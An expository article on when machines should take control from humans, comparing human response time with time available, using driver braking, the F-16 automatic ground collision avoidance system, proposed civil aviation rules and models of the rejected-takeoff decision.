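# Human Response Time and Available Time as a Test for Automatic Takeover

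## How time available is compared with time required

Automatic takeover means that a machine takes or keeps control of an action without waiting for a human command. Aircraft, cars, chemical plants and nuclear plants all have systems that do this. The usual justification is that some hazards develop faster than a person can notice them, decide what to do and act.

A car is travelling at 55 mph on a dry road when a pedestrian steps out 200 feet ahead. The car covers 80.7 feet every second, according to a table in the National Academies' *Diagnostic Assessment and Countermeasure Selection* (2024), a US handbook for road-safety engineers. Under hard braking (0.7 g, say), it needs about 144 feet to stop, which leaves 56 feet, or 0.7 seconds, before the brakes must come on. Drivers react more slowly than that, taking an estimated 1.5 seconds for surprises such as a sudden intrusion into their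 path, according to a figure cited in *A farewell to brake reaction times* (Markkula et al., 2016). A driver who took 1.5 seconds would still be doing about 37 mph on reaching the pedestrian, while a braking system that reacted in 0.3 seconds would stop the car about 30 feet short.

The test for automatic takeover compares two durations. Time available runs from the first indication of a hazard to the last moment at which an action can still prevent the harm (0.7 seconds here). Time required is how long a person or crew needs to detect the problem, decide what to do and do it (1.5 seconds here). The time margin is time available minus time required, and if it is negative too often, the designer has a reason to let a machine act. A design's human-response threshold is the time available below which it no longer relies on a human. Neither time available nor time required is a fixed number,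 and analysts can get quite different results depending on when they start timing.

### Detection, decision and action

A response has three stages: the person detects that something is wrong, decides what to do, and acts. The National Academies add a step called identification between detection and decision. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, 2022), which sets out a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) method for estimating how often people fail at a task, has a similar step called understanding. Both steps can be counted as part of decision, since a person who is still working out what is wrong hasn't yet decided what to do about it.

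Surprise is the biggest influence in the driving data. Markkula et al. summarise a much-cited 2000 review by Marc Green. He put brake reaction time at 0.70 to 0.75 seconds for events the driver fully anticipates, 1.25 seconds for unexpected but common ones such as the brake lights of the car in front, and 1.5 seconds for real surprises. The driver makes the same movement in every case, so surprise alone roughly doubles the time. According to the National Academies, poor contrast, glare, roadside clutter and fatigue can slow a driver further.

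Reaction time also increases with the number of possible responses, but Hick's law says the increase is logarithmic, so going from two options to four adds about as much time as going from eight to sixteen. In *How Relevant is Hick's Law for HCI?*, Liu, Gori and colleagues warn that people often misread the law, and argue that it counts against the popular design principle that fewer options are better. Removing a few buttons from an emergency panel probably won't save much time alone.

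When alarms compete, the operator has to work out which of them matters. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, notes that one lesson of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident was that a system may do better to suppress some alarms in certain circumstances. Even a trivial second task slows a response. In *Central interference in driving*, Levy, Pashler and Boer (2006) had people in a simulator brake whenever the car ahead showed its brake lights, while also reporting how many times a light or sound had occurred. The closer together the two signals came, the longer people took to brake. Psychologists call this delay the psychological refractory period. The brain seems to finish choosing one response before it starts choosing the next.

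Action is often the shortest stage for a driver and the longest for a plant operator, who may first have to walk to a valve, fetch tools and put on protective equipment. Movements take less time with practice and more time when they are complex. Visual Expert, a human factors website run by Marc Green, adds that the high arousal of an emergency speeds up gross movements but impairs fine ones. In a crisis, a person may therefore stamp on a brake pedal faster than usual but have more trouble setting a small dial.

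### Working back from the harm

An analyst finds the time available by working backwards from the harm. In the pedestrian example, the car is 200 feet away and would reach the person in 2.5 seconds, but the driver has less time than that to respond because the car needs 144 feet to stop. The driver has to start braking within the first 56 feet, which the car covers in 0.7 seconds. At 300 feet the driver would have had 1.9 seconds, so reducing the distance by a third removes almost two thirds of the time available.

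The NRC method counts the machine's own delay as part of the time required. If operators have to cool a reactor below a certain temperature, the time required includes the cooling itself as well as the time they take to turn the control. The margin is the same as when the delay is subtracted from the time available. An analyst must count the delay in one of the two figures, and a measurement of how quickly people press a button does not include it.

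The comparison depends just as much on when the clock starts. Suppose a parked van hides the pedestrian for the first second of the walk into the road. The driver has 1.7 seconds counted from the event, but only 0.7 seconds counted from the first sight of the pedestrian. Only the second figure is useful for judging the driver, since nobody can respond to something they can't perceive. Nuclear analysts likewise subtract the delay before the first cue from the total window. The first figure still matters to a designer, because a sensor that could detect the pedestrian behind the van would give a driver or an automatic system an extra second.

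Visual Expert distinguishes two definitions of response time in driving research. One measures from the first opportunity to see the hazard, and the other from when the driver perceives it. In a 1986 study by Olson and Sivak, drivers returned to the scene and said where they had first seen the obstacle. Measuring from that point leaves out most of the detection stage, so comparing the result with an available time counted from first visibility overstates the margin.

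Studies also end the response interval at different points. The National Academies' interval ends when the driver begins to press the pedal or turn the wheel, whereas the NRC's ends when the operator finishes the task. Two published "response times" may therefore measure different things, and comparisons between drivers and control-room operators have to allow for that.

### Why the average is not enough

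The time required to respond varies between people, and for the same person from one occasion to the next. Most responses take close to a typical time, a few are somewhat faster, and a few are much slower, so the distribution has a long right tail. This is because nerves and muscles limit how fast anyone can respond, while someone can look the wrong way or pursue a mistaken diagnosis for any length of time. The NRC staff recommend a lognormal distribution for these times, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve. They rely on an analysis by Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, which fitted four kinds of distribution to completion times for operator actions and found that the lognormal matched best.

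The quantity of interest is then the chance that the response comes too late:

$$P_{\text{late}} = P(T_{\text{required}} > T_{\text{available}})$$

Suppose, for illustration, that the time required is lognormal with a median of 2.5 seconds and a log standard deviation of 0.5, which measures how far the slow cases spread from the typical one. With 5 seconds available, twice the median, the person is late in about 8% of cases. This falls to 2% with 7 seconds and 0.3% with 10 seconds. The mean time required is about 2.8 seconds, so a designer who looked only at the mean might think 5 seconds generous. If the designer allowed exactly the mean, people would be late 40% of the time.

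Jefferson, Coles and colleagues (2024) write in *Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability* that analysts in the nuclear industry typically reduce the time required to a single figure, such as the mean, the maximum or the 95th percentile. They say such figures have served the industry well but can mask the risk from variation among crews and conditions. Highway design allows for variation more crudely. The mean response to an unexpected object was about 1.1 seconds in *Driver Perception–Brake Response in Stopping Sight Distance Situations*, a report on four braking studies, while the US highway design guide uses 2.5 seconds to cover most drivers under most conditions.

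Time available is uncertain as well. The road may be wet, or the pedestrian may walk faster than expected. If the two quantities vary independently, the formula becomes

$$P_{\text{late}} = \int_0^\infty \left[1 - F_{\text{required}}(t)\right] f_{\text{available}}(t)\,dt$$

where $F_{\text{required}}(t)$ is the probability that the person has finished by time $t$, and $f_{\text{available}}(t)$ is the probability density of the time available. In words: for each time the situation might allow, take the chance that the person needs longer, and weight it by how likely that much time is. The NRC method warns that using a single value for time available leads to an underestimate of lateness.

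The table extends the illustrative case, keeping the 2.5-second median in all three columns. The first column uses a log standard deviation of 0.28, the NRC's suggested value for control-room actions, only to show the effect of a narrower spread. The last column treats the time available as lognormal too, with a log standard deviation of 0.3.

| Median time available | Late, spread 0.28 | Late, spread 0.5 | Late, spread 0.5 and time available uncertain |
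|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 0.7% | 8% | 12% |
| 7 s | 0.01% | 2% | 4% |
| 10 s | under 0.001% | 0.3% | 0.9% |

The result depends heavily on the spread of response times, which is much harder to measure than the median because a study of thirty volunteers may include none of the rare slow cases that matter. Visual Expert reports a 2021 study of real crashes and near-crashes by Wood and Zhang, in which mean response times were 2.03 and 1.60 seconds, with standard deviations of about 1.5 seconds in both groups. A lognormal distribution with those figures would have a log standard deviation of roughly 0.7 to 0.8, so 0.5 is not a pessimistic choice for drivers.

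The integral assumes that the time people need does not depend on the time they have, but the same study suggests that it may. Wood and Zhang found the fastest responses in the most severe crashes, probably because urgency makes people hurry. Response times from relaxed situations may therefore overstate how slow people are in desperate ones. But hurrying can also cause mistakes. The NRC method calculates the probability of being late, $P_{\text{late}}$, assuming operators work at a normal pace, and accounts for time pressure in a separate probability, $P_c$, of getting the task wrong with adequate time. The overall chance of failure is $1 - (1 - P_c)(1 - P_{\text{late}})$. With 3% for error and 8% for lateness, it is about 11%.

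### From a warning to immediate action

A designer who finds the lateness figure too high can give the computer more authority without removing the human altogether. Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, introduced a scale of levels of automation that many later researchers adopted. In the ten-level version that Inagaki reproduces, the computer gives no help at level 1, and at the next few levels it offers options, narrows them down, or suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it allows the human a limited time to veto before it goes ahead. From level 7 upwards it acts first, and the levels differ only in what it reports to the human afterwards, until at level 10 it ignores the human.

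These arrangements differ in what happens when the person is late. A warning can shorten detection, but the person still has to decide and act, and a slow response still ends in harm. A late response also ends in harm when the machine waits for approval, and someone too busy to act may well be too busy to approve. With a veto, the machine acts unless the person stops it, so it can respond to the hazard even if the person is late, but a late veto won't stop it from acting on a mistake.

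In a design similar to the veto, the machine acts only if the human has not. Inagaki gives the example of a combat aircraft system that warns of an impending collision with the ground and takes control if the pilot doesn't respond, and places it at level 6. A machine that needs only 0.3 seconds, for example, can leave the human nearly all of the available time and still act before it runs out. If the human is late in 8% of cases and the machine independently fails in 1% of those, the hazard gets through about once in 1,250 occasions.

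Sometimes there isn't enough time even for that, and the machine has to act at once. The Aegis system, which defends warships, has modes for several of these arrangements. In one, the operator controls everything. In another, the system prepares the weapon automatically, but the operator must press the fire button. In the fully automatic mode, the system defends the ship without intervention. Inagaki justifies this mode by the time available to react, which is so short that the operator may not complete the required actions.

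Many researchers hold that the human should always keep the final authority over automation. But William Rouse, an early researcher on adaptive aids for pilots, pointed out in 1988 that people need an aid most when they have the least attention to spare for managing it. The laboratory results that Inagaki reviews are mixed. Hancock, Arthur and Caird found that people managed a shared resource more efficiently when they chose when to switch the automation on. Harris and colleagues found that leaving the switch to people might work less well when workload could change abruptly, which is closer to what happens in an emergency.

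Still, a slow human response does not by itself justify automatic takeover, because the machine can be wrong. Its hardware can break, its software can contain errors, and its sensors can report a hazard that isn't there. An operator who knows this may feel obliged to watch the machine constantly, and this extra task can slow the next response. The comparison also depends on how often real hazards and false activations occur. Suppose, again for illustration, that a real hazard with 5 seconds available occurs on one car journey in a thousand, and that an automatic brake also fires without cause on one journey in a thousand. Over 100,000 journeys there are 100 real hazards, and the driver responds too late to about eight of them. The brake could help in those eight cases, but it would also produce 100 nuisance activations, meaning automatic actions in situations the human would have handled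 safely. An unneeded stop on an empty road does very little harm, but with a lorry close behind it could cause the kind of crash the brake is meant to prevent. For this reason, Inagaki's analysis of engine failures on takeoff weighs each error by how serious its consequences are.

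## Automatic ground collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

Fighter pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are concentrating on something else, have lost their sense of which way is up, or have passed out. Accident investigators call this controlled flight into terrain. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations* (Griffin, Turner et al., 2012) reports that it was the main cause of death in US Air Force fighters and accounted for a quarter of the fighters destroyed over forty years.

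The Air Force first tried ground collision warnings. A warning has to come early enough for the pilot to react and manoeuvre, so a pilot who is flying low on purpose will often get one when he or she was about to pull up anyway. Griffin and colleagues report that pilots learned to ignore the warnings, or missed them because they were overloaded, fixated on one task, disoriented or unconscious. More training didn't prevent the accidents, and a pilot's experience made no difference to the accident rate.

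The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes over an aircraft's controls to keep it from hitting the ground. It came out of nearly three decades of research by the F-16's manufacturer, the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) and NASA, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. A 1980s version measured only the height of the ground directly below, so it could not detect a hill ahead. In 1992 the developers switched to a stored digital map of the terrain.

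### From prediction to recovery

The software repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began at that instant. The F-16 recovers by rolling until its wings are level, then pulling up at 5 g (five times the force of gravity).

The software then uses the aircraft's position and heading to select a fan-shaped area of the map covering the ground ahead. If the aircraft is turning, the area bends into the turn. In a steep dive, the area becomes an octagon because the aircraft could come out of the dive in any direction. The software divides the area into strips across the flight path and keeps only the highest point in each, which produces a two-dimensional side profile of the terrain.

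Finally, the system compares the predicted recovery path with this terrain profile. If any part of the path touches the terrain, the flight control computer rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up, overriding the pilot's inputs if necessary, and returns control to the pilot soon afterwards. Separate monitors check whether the navigation and other components are working well enough for a safe automatic recovery.

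Because the software checks the recovery path and not the current one, a pilot can point the aircraft straight at a hillside without triggering an automatic recovery, if a recovery started now would still clear the hill. The time left, which is implicit in this check, is how much longer the aircraft could continue before the recovery path touched the ground.

### Time available in a dive

Suppose an F-16 is diving at 450 knots (760 feet per second) towards flat ground, at an angle of 30 degrees. It is losing 380 feet of height every second, so from 2,500 feet it would hit the ground in 6.6 seconds. The pilot has less time than that, because the recovery itself uses up height. At constant speed, the height needed is roughly

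$$h = V t \sin\gamma + \frac{V^2}{g}\ln\frac{n-\cos\gamma}{n-1}$$

where $V$ is the speed, $\gamma$ the dive angle, $g$ the acceleration of gravity and $n$ the strength of the pull-up in g. The delay $t$ covers the roll and the build-up of g, and one second is a reasonable guess for illustration. The delay costs 380 feet and the pull-up about 590, for a total of 970 feet. The time available is therefore the time the aircraft takes to descend the other 1,530 feet, which is 4.0 seconds.

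| Dive angle | Height lost per second | Height needed to recover | Time to impact from 2,500 ft | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 197 ft | 350 ft | 12.7 s | 10.9 s |
| 30° | 380 ft | 970 ft | 6.6 s | 4.0 s |
| 45° | 537 ft | 1,800 ft | 4.7 s | 1.3 s |
| 60° | 658 ft | 2,770 ft | 3.8 s | none |

In a 60-degree dive, the aircraft is almost four seconds from hitting the ground, but neither a pilot nor a computer can prevent the crash with a 5 g pull-up.

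If the system in this example waited until half a second remained, it would act at about 1,160 feet in the 30-degree dive. Even a fully prepared driver needs more than half a second to brake.

### Why the system waits

An attentive pilot will normally have pulled up well before the last half-second. A pilot who is still diving then has probably not noticed the danger, and would now notice it too late to escape. The automatic takeover therefore almost never conflicts with what the pilot is trying to do. According to Griffin and colleagues, the advantage of an automatic system over a warning is that it can act after the pilot has lost the chance to avoid the collision. A conflict is still possible if the map or the navigation is wrong, or if a pilot deliberately flies closer to the ground than the designers expected.

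The designers had to know how close to the ground pilots choose to fly. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* describes developing the criteria for nuisance activations with a Pilot Activated Recovery System, in which the pilot triggers the recovery. Pilots have little reason to complain of interference if the automatic system starts its recovery later than they would have.

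Air Force test teams rate the risk of a planned dive by the time available. They treat more than 8 seconds as routine, less than 4 as medium risk and less than 2.5 as high risk, according to *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Below 1.5 seconds, they require a well-tested automatic recovery system. These figures are for trained crews who are expecting to pull out, and LeClair and colleagues say that nobody has validated the crash probabilities attached to them.

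The system also has to act earlier if the pull-up is weaker. A 2 g recovery from the same 30-degree dive would need about 2,640 feet instead of 970, so it would have to start more than four seconds earlier, when many pilots would still be diving on purpose. LeClair and colleagues report that NASA studies and military experience both showed that the automatic recovery should pull about as hard as a pilot would.

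Auto GCAS must, in order of priority, avoid causing an accident, avoid stopping the pilot from carrying out the mission, and prevent collisions with the ground. If preventing a collision might break either of the first two requirements, the system goes inactive. The mission ranks above preventing collisions because pilots may switch off a system that interferes with it, which would leave them with no protection. Suppose one design acts early and prevents 98% of crashes when on, but annoys pilots enough that they disable it on one flight in five. If crashes are equally likely on all flights, it prevents about 78% of them. A design that acts later and prevents only 90% of crashes when on would save more pilots if they always left it on.

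The evidence on trust fits this. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, a study of test pilots by Lyons, Ho and colleagues, found that trust depended partly on a nuisance-free algorithm, recoveries that matched how pilots prefer to fly, and training that demonstrated the system's reliability. The ranking still leaves some crashes that the system will not try to prevent. For example, LeClair and colleagues describe an interlock that disables the system when the landing gear is down.

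### Aircraft and pilots saved

Flight tests ended in 2010 after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure, according to Air Combat Command, which runs the Air Force's fighter units. These results are good evidence that the manoeuvre works, although they are consistent with a true failure rate as high as about 1 in 560. They are weaker evidence about nuisance activations in everyday flying.

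The system entered service in 2014. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September of that year. The laboratory also estimates that controlled flight into terrain causes 75% of F-16 deaths and that the system can prevent 98% of those. By these estimates, it could prevent nearly three quarters of all F-16 deaths.

On 5 May 2016 a pilot from an allied country passed out during a training manoeuvre in an F-16, and the automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto-GCAS) rolled the aircraft upright and recovered it, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. Jackman (2016), in *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot*, notes that this was considered the system's fourth confirmed save. An unconscious pilot's response time is in effect unlimited, so an earlier warning would not have helped. The system also had no human decision to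 override, which makes machine authority easier to justify here than in the takeoff decisions that Inagaki analysed mathematically.

AFRL moved automatic ground collision avoidance to the F-35 in 2019, and the US Navy will begin fitting it to its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to a 2026 Aviation Week report. In December 2026, Maariv's *עסקה בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* reported that Israel had signed a contract worth tens of millions of dollars to equip its F-16s with a system that takes over even if the pilot is unconscious.

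### Proposed rules for civil aircraft

Small private aircraft crash far more often than airliners, and most have no terrain warning system. *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA’s Expandable Vehicle Autonomy* (Hook, Urban and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that automatic ground collision avoidance could prevent up to 26% of fatal accidents in general aviation (roughly, civil flying other than commercial transport). This would save about 110 lives a year in the United States.

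LeClair and colleagues propose judging a civil system partly by its risk ratio, a measure borrowed from the systems that prevent collisions between airliners. It is the risk of collision with the system divided by the risk without it:

$$\text{risk ratio} = \frac{R_{\text{not preventable}} + R_{\text{unresolved}} + R_{\text{induced}}}{R_{\text{without system}}}$$

The numerator adds the collisions that the system isn't designed to prevent, those that happen even though it intervenes, and those it causes. Suppose a fleet would have 100 collisions without the system. If it has 10, 5 and 2 of these respectively with the system, the ratio is 17/100, or 0.17. A ratio above 1 would mean that the system made flying more dangerous.

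LeClair and colleagues do not think regulators should count all deaths equally, as the ratio does. A failed rescue leaves the pilot no worse off than without the system, whereas a false activation can kill someone who was safe. They suggest a failure rate of up to 1 in 1,000 flight hours for clearing the terrain. For false activations that create a risk of collision, they suggest a limit of 1 in 10,000 hours near airports and 1 in 100,000 in cruise.

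Their other criterion is available reaction time, which is called time available in the worked example. They would use it to define when a flight path is hazardous enough for the machine to act. From that point on, the machine only has to fail less often than an average pilot would. Based on limited flight tests, they consider it acceptable for a system to act with 4 to 10 seconds left when a civil pilot is unaware and disoriented.

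The system cannot directly detect whether the pilot is unaware, and an alert pilot with 8 seconds left may have everything under control. LeClair and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which the system acts at a point where 1 flight in 1,000 would go on to hit the ground, and is worth having if it fails less often than that. With that trigger, 999 of every 1,000 activations would be unnecessary, so pilots might switch off a system that passes a test based on collision risk.

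For that reason the proposal also limits nuisance activations to one per 1,000 hours of cruise at least 1,000 feet above mountainous ground, and one per 10 hours of continuous flight at the minimum clearance in mountains.

### Replaying ordinary flights

LeClair and colleagues drew on a flight test of NASA collision-avoidance software in a small aircraft. Over 53 flights and 61.3 hours, the software produced few nuisance activations, and it avoided the terrain when the crew recreated real accidents. The team also found critical deficiencies in the software. Sixty-one hours of flying can't show whether an event happens less than once in 10,000, and LeClair and colleagues recommend large numbers of randomised simulations to estimate such rates.

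Hook and colleagues tested another version of the software on a much larger scale. They replayed through it the position signals that Cessna 172s had broadcast around Van Nuys airport in California between January and April 2021, to find out when it would have taken control. No pilot experienced an activation. The data covered 8,241 flight segments and 3,377 hours.

The software would have taken over at least once in 34% of the segments. It produced 6,757 activations, or two an hour. That rate is twenty times the looser of the limits LeClair and colleagues propose. Most activations happened near runways, often when pilots were practising landings by touching down and taking off again. Hook and colleagues warn that an automatic manoeuvre at that moment could endanger the aircraft.

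In their summary, the researchers count all 34% as unneeded, which is probably somewhat too high. When they examined individual flights, they judged several activations warranted, including some that occurred while a pilot was practising emergency landings. Other activations came from bad data, such as a recorded altitude that suddenly dropped to nearly zero. The broadcasts also left out the aircraft's bank angle, so the researchers had to estimate it, and they ignored the wind. Still, these problems are unlikely to explain most of the activations.

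The software suppressed activations inside rectangles drawn around known runways. In the March data, this raised the share of segments without an activation from 40% to 66%. Many of the remaining activations occurred just outside the rectangles, so Hook and colleagues suggest suppressing all activations within a set distance of a runway. This would presumably reduce nuisance activations further, but it would also remove protection from a pilot about to hit the ground just short of the runway.

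Protection was much better, with the software preventing 98.45% of collisions in more than 60,000 simulated emergencies. Many of the failures involved aircraft near their stalling speed in very mountainous terrain. Most activations kept the aircraft well clear of the ground, which suggests that the software could wait longer before activating.

### Why the last moment comes earlier for a small aircraft

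Even a well-tuned civil system can't copy the fighter's threshold, because a small aircraft is much less able to escape. Civil autopilots generally pull less than 2 g, and a light aircraft climbs slowly. If a light aircraft is flying at 80 knots towards a long ridge whose top is 300 feet higher, and can climb at 500 feet a minute, it needs 36 seconds to reach the height of the ridge. A system that could only climb straight ahead would therefore have to act 36 seconds before the ridge, when the pilot may well be looking at the scenery and planning to turn.

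A turn gives the system more time. At the same speed, an aircraft banked at 30 degrees can turn away from the ridge in a little under 1,000 feet, so it can wait until about 7 seconds before the ridge to start turning. The NASA software makes use of this by continuously predicting a climbing left turn, a straight climb and a climbing right turn, and it acts only when the last usable option is about to stop working. LeClair and colleagues think that having several escape routes may make a gentle autopilot adequate, but with 7 seconds left, an alert pilot may still intend to do something else.

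The autopilot's limits are another obstacle. The manual for one common model requires pilots to disengage it below 800 feet, or below 200 feet on approach, but a system that acts only at the last moment will often need to do so at lower altitudes. LeClair and colleagues think manufacturers could amend such limits for emergency use once they have shown that the system performs safely. Military users accept some nuisance activations as part of combat flying, but LeClair and colleagues believe civil systems must have fewer because private pilots already ignore or disable the warning systems they have.

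## Engine failure during takeoff

When a fighter is about to hit the ground, pulling up is nearly always right. An engine failure on the runway is harder, because the right response changes within a few seconds. Early in the takeoff run the pilot should stop, but later there isn't enough runway left to stop, so the pilot should take off on the remaining power and come back to land.

The changeover from stopping to continuing comes at a speed called V1, which depends on the aircraft's weight, the runway and the weather. The FAA's *Pilot Guide to Takeoff Safety* gives V1 two meanings. It is the highest speed at which the pilot can begin to stop and still come to rest on the runway. It is also the lowest speed at which the aircraft can lose an engine, continue the takeoff, and be 35 feet up by the end of the runway. The two limits typically coincide when the aircraft is as heavy as the runway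 allows. A lighter aircraft has runway to spare, but few airlines tell their pilots how much.

Pilots often call V1 the decision speed, which the FAA considers misleading because the pilot must already have decided by then. The official stopping distances assume that the engine fails at least one second before V1, which gives the pilot that second to recognise the failure. Inagaki estimates that the pilot has one or two seconds to notice the alert, work out what has happened, decide whether to stop, and pull back the throttles. Near V1, a heavy jet travels 200 to 300 feet and gains 3 to 6 knots every second.

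Test pilots who measure stopping distances know in advance that they will stop, so they typically brake, close the throttles and raise the speedbrakes within a second. Manufacturers therefore add a margin for ordinary pilots. In more recent designs, this is the distance the aircraft covers in two seconds. According to the FAA, the margin is for carrying out the stop, and pilots should not use it to decide whether to stop.

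The time available to stop depends on when the engine fails. If V1 is 140 knots and the aircraft gains 4 knots a second, the pilot has 20 seconds if an engine fails at 60 knots, but only one second if it fails at 136 knots. After V1 it is too late to stop, but continuing doesn't require a quick decision because the aircraft is already accelerating.

### Wrong and late stops

Pilots rarely reject a takeoff (abandon it on the runway), and most rejected takeoffs are harmless. The FAA estimates that pilots of Western-built jets had rejected 143,000 of 430 million takeoffs by the end of 2003. In 97 recorded accidents and serious incidents, the aircraft ran off the end of the runway, and more than 400 people died in these overruns. More than three quarters of rejected takeoffs begin at 80 knots or less. Only about 2% begin above 120 knots, but these account for most of the overruns, roughly one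 for every thirty high-speed stops.

Only about a fifth of the 97 rejected takeoffs followed an engine failure or an engine warning. In 55% of the 97, the pilot began to stop after V1. The FAA judges that about 52% of the aircraft could have taken off and landed safely. In one case, the copilot's side window came open at four knots above V1. The crew rejected the takeoff, and the aircraft hit a blast fence and caught fire.

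The industry introduced a training programme in 1993 to reduce such mistakes. *Rejecting a Takeoff After V1…Why Does It (Still) Happen?* (van Es, 2010) examined whether it had worked, using 135 accidents and serious incidents from 1980 to 2008 in which the pilot began to stop after V1. The rate of these events per takeoff fell by about 25% after 1993, though more reliable engines and better tyres could also explain that. The share of these pilots who should have continued fell only slightly, from 51% to 44%. In both periods about a third were right to stop, and the remaining cases were unclear.

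The sample contains only events that ended badly or nearly did. It leaves out pilots who correctly continued and late stops that ended safely on a long runway, so it can't show how often pilots choose wrongly. Within the sample, slow execution was a small part of the problem. After 1993, only 11% of these pilots made the decision to stop before V1 and then acted too late. The other 89% did not decide until after V1. Some had probably been hesitating since before V1, while others faced a problem that arose later.

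Simulator studies cited by van Es suggest that one second is too short for many pilots. In a 1970 Qantas study, an engine failed unexpectedly just before V1. A crew member called out the failure within two seconds in 86% of cases. After the call, 35% of pilots took two seconds or more to act, and 17% took more than four. Harris and Khan tested experienced airline pilots on a simple Boeing 747 simulator and found that they responded faster as the aircraft sped up, but more slowly again as it approached V1. In five real accidents for which van Es lists times, the pilots took between 0.8 and 4 seconds to act after recognising the problem.

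### Inagaki's model of the decision

Inagaki asked whether the pilot or a computer should decide what to do once an engine failure alert has sounded. His model allows for false alerts. It also allows for the pilot to judge the alert correctly, judge it wrongly, or hesitate because the signs are unclear, since a burst tyre or a bird strike can feel much like an engine failure. How serious a wrong or late decision is in the model depends on the situation, above all on the aircraft's speed.

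The equations here are a simplified version of the model, and the numbers are invented. Let $q$ be the probability that an alert is false. The pilot misjudges the alert with probability $w$, hesitates with probability $h$, and otherwise gets it right in time. There are three losses, each measured against the best action in that situation, so a correct decision costs nothing:

- $S$ is the loss from stopping when nothing was wrong.
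- $G$ is the loss from continuing with a failed engine.
- $H$ is the loss when a pilot hesitates and then stops late.

Below V1, the computer follows the standard rule and stops the aircraft at every alert. It is right if the engine has failed, and loses $S$ if the alert is false:

$$E_{\text{computer}} = qS$$

The pilot can do better than this by recognising a false alert and carrying on, but can also make two kinds of error. If the engine has really failed, a misjudgement costs $G$ and a hesitation costs $H$. If the alert is false, a misjudgement costs $S$ and a hesitation again costs $H$. Weighting these by their probabilities gives

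$$E_{\text{pilot}} = (1-q)(wG + hH) + q(wS + hH) = hH + w\left[(1-q)G + qS\right]$$

The computer is the better choice when its expected loss is smaller, which happens when the share of false alerts is below

$$q^* = \frac{hH + wG}{(1-w)S + wG}$$

At 60 knots, $H$ and $G$ are both tiny because a pilot who hesitates or misreads the alert has many seconds to correct the mistake. The limit $q^*$ is then close to zero, so even a few false alerts are enough to favour leaving the decision to the pilot. Close to V1, a pilot who hesitates and then stops may run off the runway, so $H$ becomes very large and $q^*$ rises with it.

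Inagaki's result has the same pattern. He proved that the pilot should decide when the aircraft is far below V1, and that the computer should decide when the aircraft is almost at V1 and the pilot may hesitate. At speeds in between, who should decide depends on the situation. For instance, with five seconds left, a three-second hesitation does no harm but a six-second one does. In the 2000 paper on the model, Inagaki concludes that designers should neither automate the decision completely nor always leave it to the pilot.

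### An example at two speeds

Suppose the pilot misjudges 5% of alerts and hesitates at 10%. Let the loss from an unneeded stop at 60 knots be 1 unit, which might represent a delay and a trip back to the gate. At that speed, let $G$ be 0.2 and $H$ be 0.1. One second before V1, an unneeded stop can burst tyres and overheat the brakes, so let $S$ be 50. The loss from continuing with a failed engine is 20, since the aircraft can very nearly meet its normal engine-out standard from there. The loss from a late stop is 200.

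| Share of alerts that are false | Pilot's loss at 60 knots | Computer's loss at 60 knots | Pilot's loss 1 s before V1 | Computer's loss 1 s before V1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.020 | 0.010 | 21.0 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 0.024 | 0.100 | 21.2 | 5.0 |
| 30% | 0.032 | 0.300 | 21.5 | 15.0 |
| 60% | 0.044 | 0.600 | 21.9 | 30.0 |

At 60 knots, the pilot should decide if more than about 2% of alerts are false. Below that rate, it makes little difference whether the pilot or the computer decides. One second before V1, the computer should decide unless more than about 43% of alerts are false.

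That 43% is the share of alerts that are false, so a sensor can reach it even if it rarely gives a false alert. Suppose engines fail at this point in one takeoff in 100,000, and the sensor detects every failure. If it also gives a false alert once in a million takeoffs, about 9% of its alerts are false and the computer should decide. If it gives a false alert once in 100,000 takeoffs, half of its alerts are false and the pilot should decide.

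The result near V1 depends even more on the chance that the pilot hesitates. If the pilot never hesitates, the limit drops from 43% to about 2%, which is why Inagaki's result for the computer includes the condition that the pilot may hesitate. Judging by the Qantas times, the 10% chance used here is probably too low for a pilot with one second left.

The limit also depends on what the pilot does after hesitating. The example assumes that the pilot eventually stops, but too late. If the pilot instead continues the takeoff whenever V1 has passed, hesitating causes a loss of 20 when the engine has failed and no loss when the alert is false, and the limit falls to about 6%. Teaching pilots to continue after V1 would therefore remove much of the case for the computer, if they reliably did so. The FAA already recommends continuing unless the pilot has reason to conclude that the aircraft is unsafe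 or unable to fly, but the accidents van Es studied suggest that some pilots will still stop.

### Better displays and automatic action

A less drastic remedy is to give the pilot clearer advice. An "Engine Failure" caution means "stop" before V1 and "go" after it, so the pilot has to check the speed to interpret it. Inagaki, Takae and Moray (1999), in *Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation*, found experimentally that a display giving the message "Go" or "Abort" was more effective. But "Abort" can be right half a second before V1 and wrong half a second after it. Inagaki and colleagues argue that this may affect pilots' trust in the automation and their self-confidence, and propose a display that shows how quickly the advice expires.

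Inagaki reports that in experiments by the same three researchers, decisions were less accurate with better displays alone than when authority passed between the pilot and the computer. He does not say how large the difference was, so it is hard to judge whether it would justify the cost and risk of an automatic system. Some difference is to be expected, since a pilot with a better display still has to act on its message.

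Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, give a more general argument for automatic action, using the example of a driver who hasn't braked for a rapidly slowing car ahead. The computer has to recognise that the situation is unsafe and that the driver isn't braking. It can then either sound a warning or brake. The probabilities of preventing the crash are

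$$P_{\text{warning}} = P_{\text{hazard detected}} \times P_{\text{inaction detected}} \times P_{\text{driver responds}}$$

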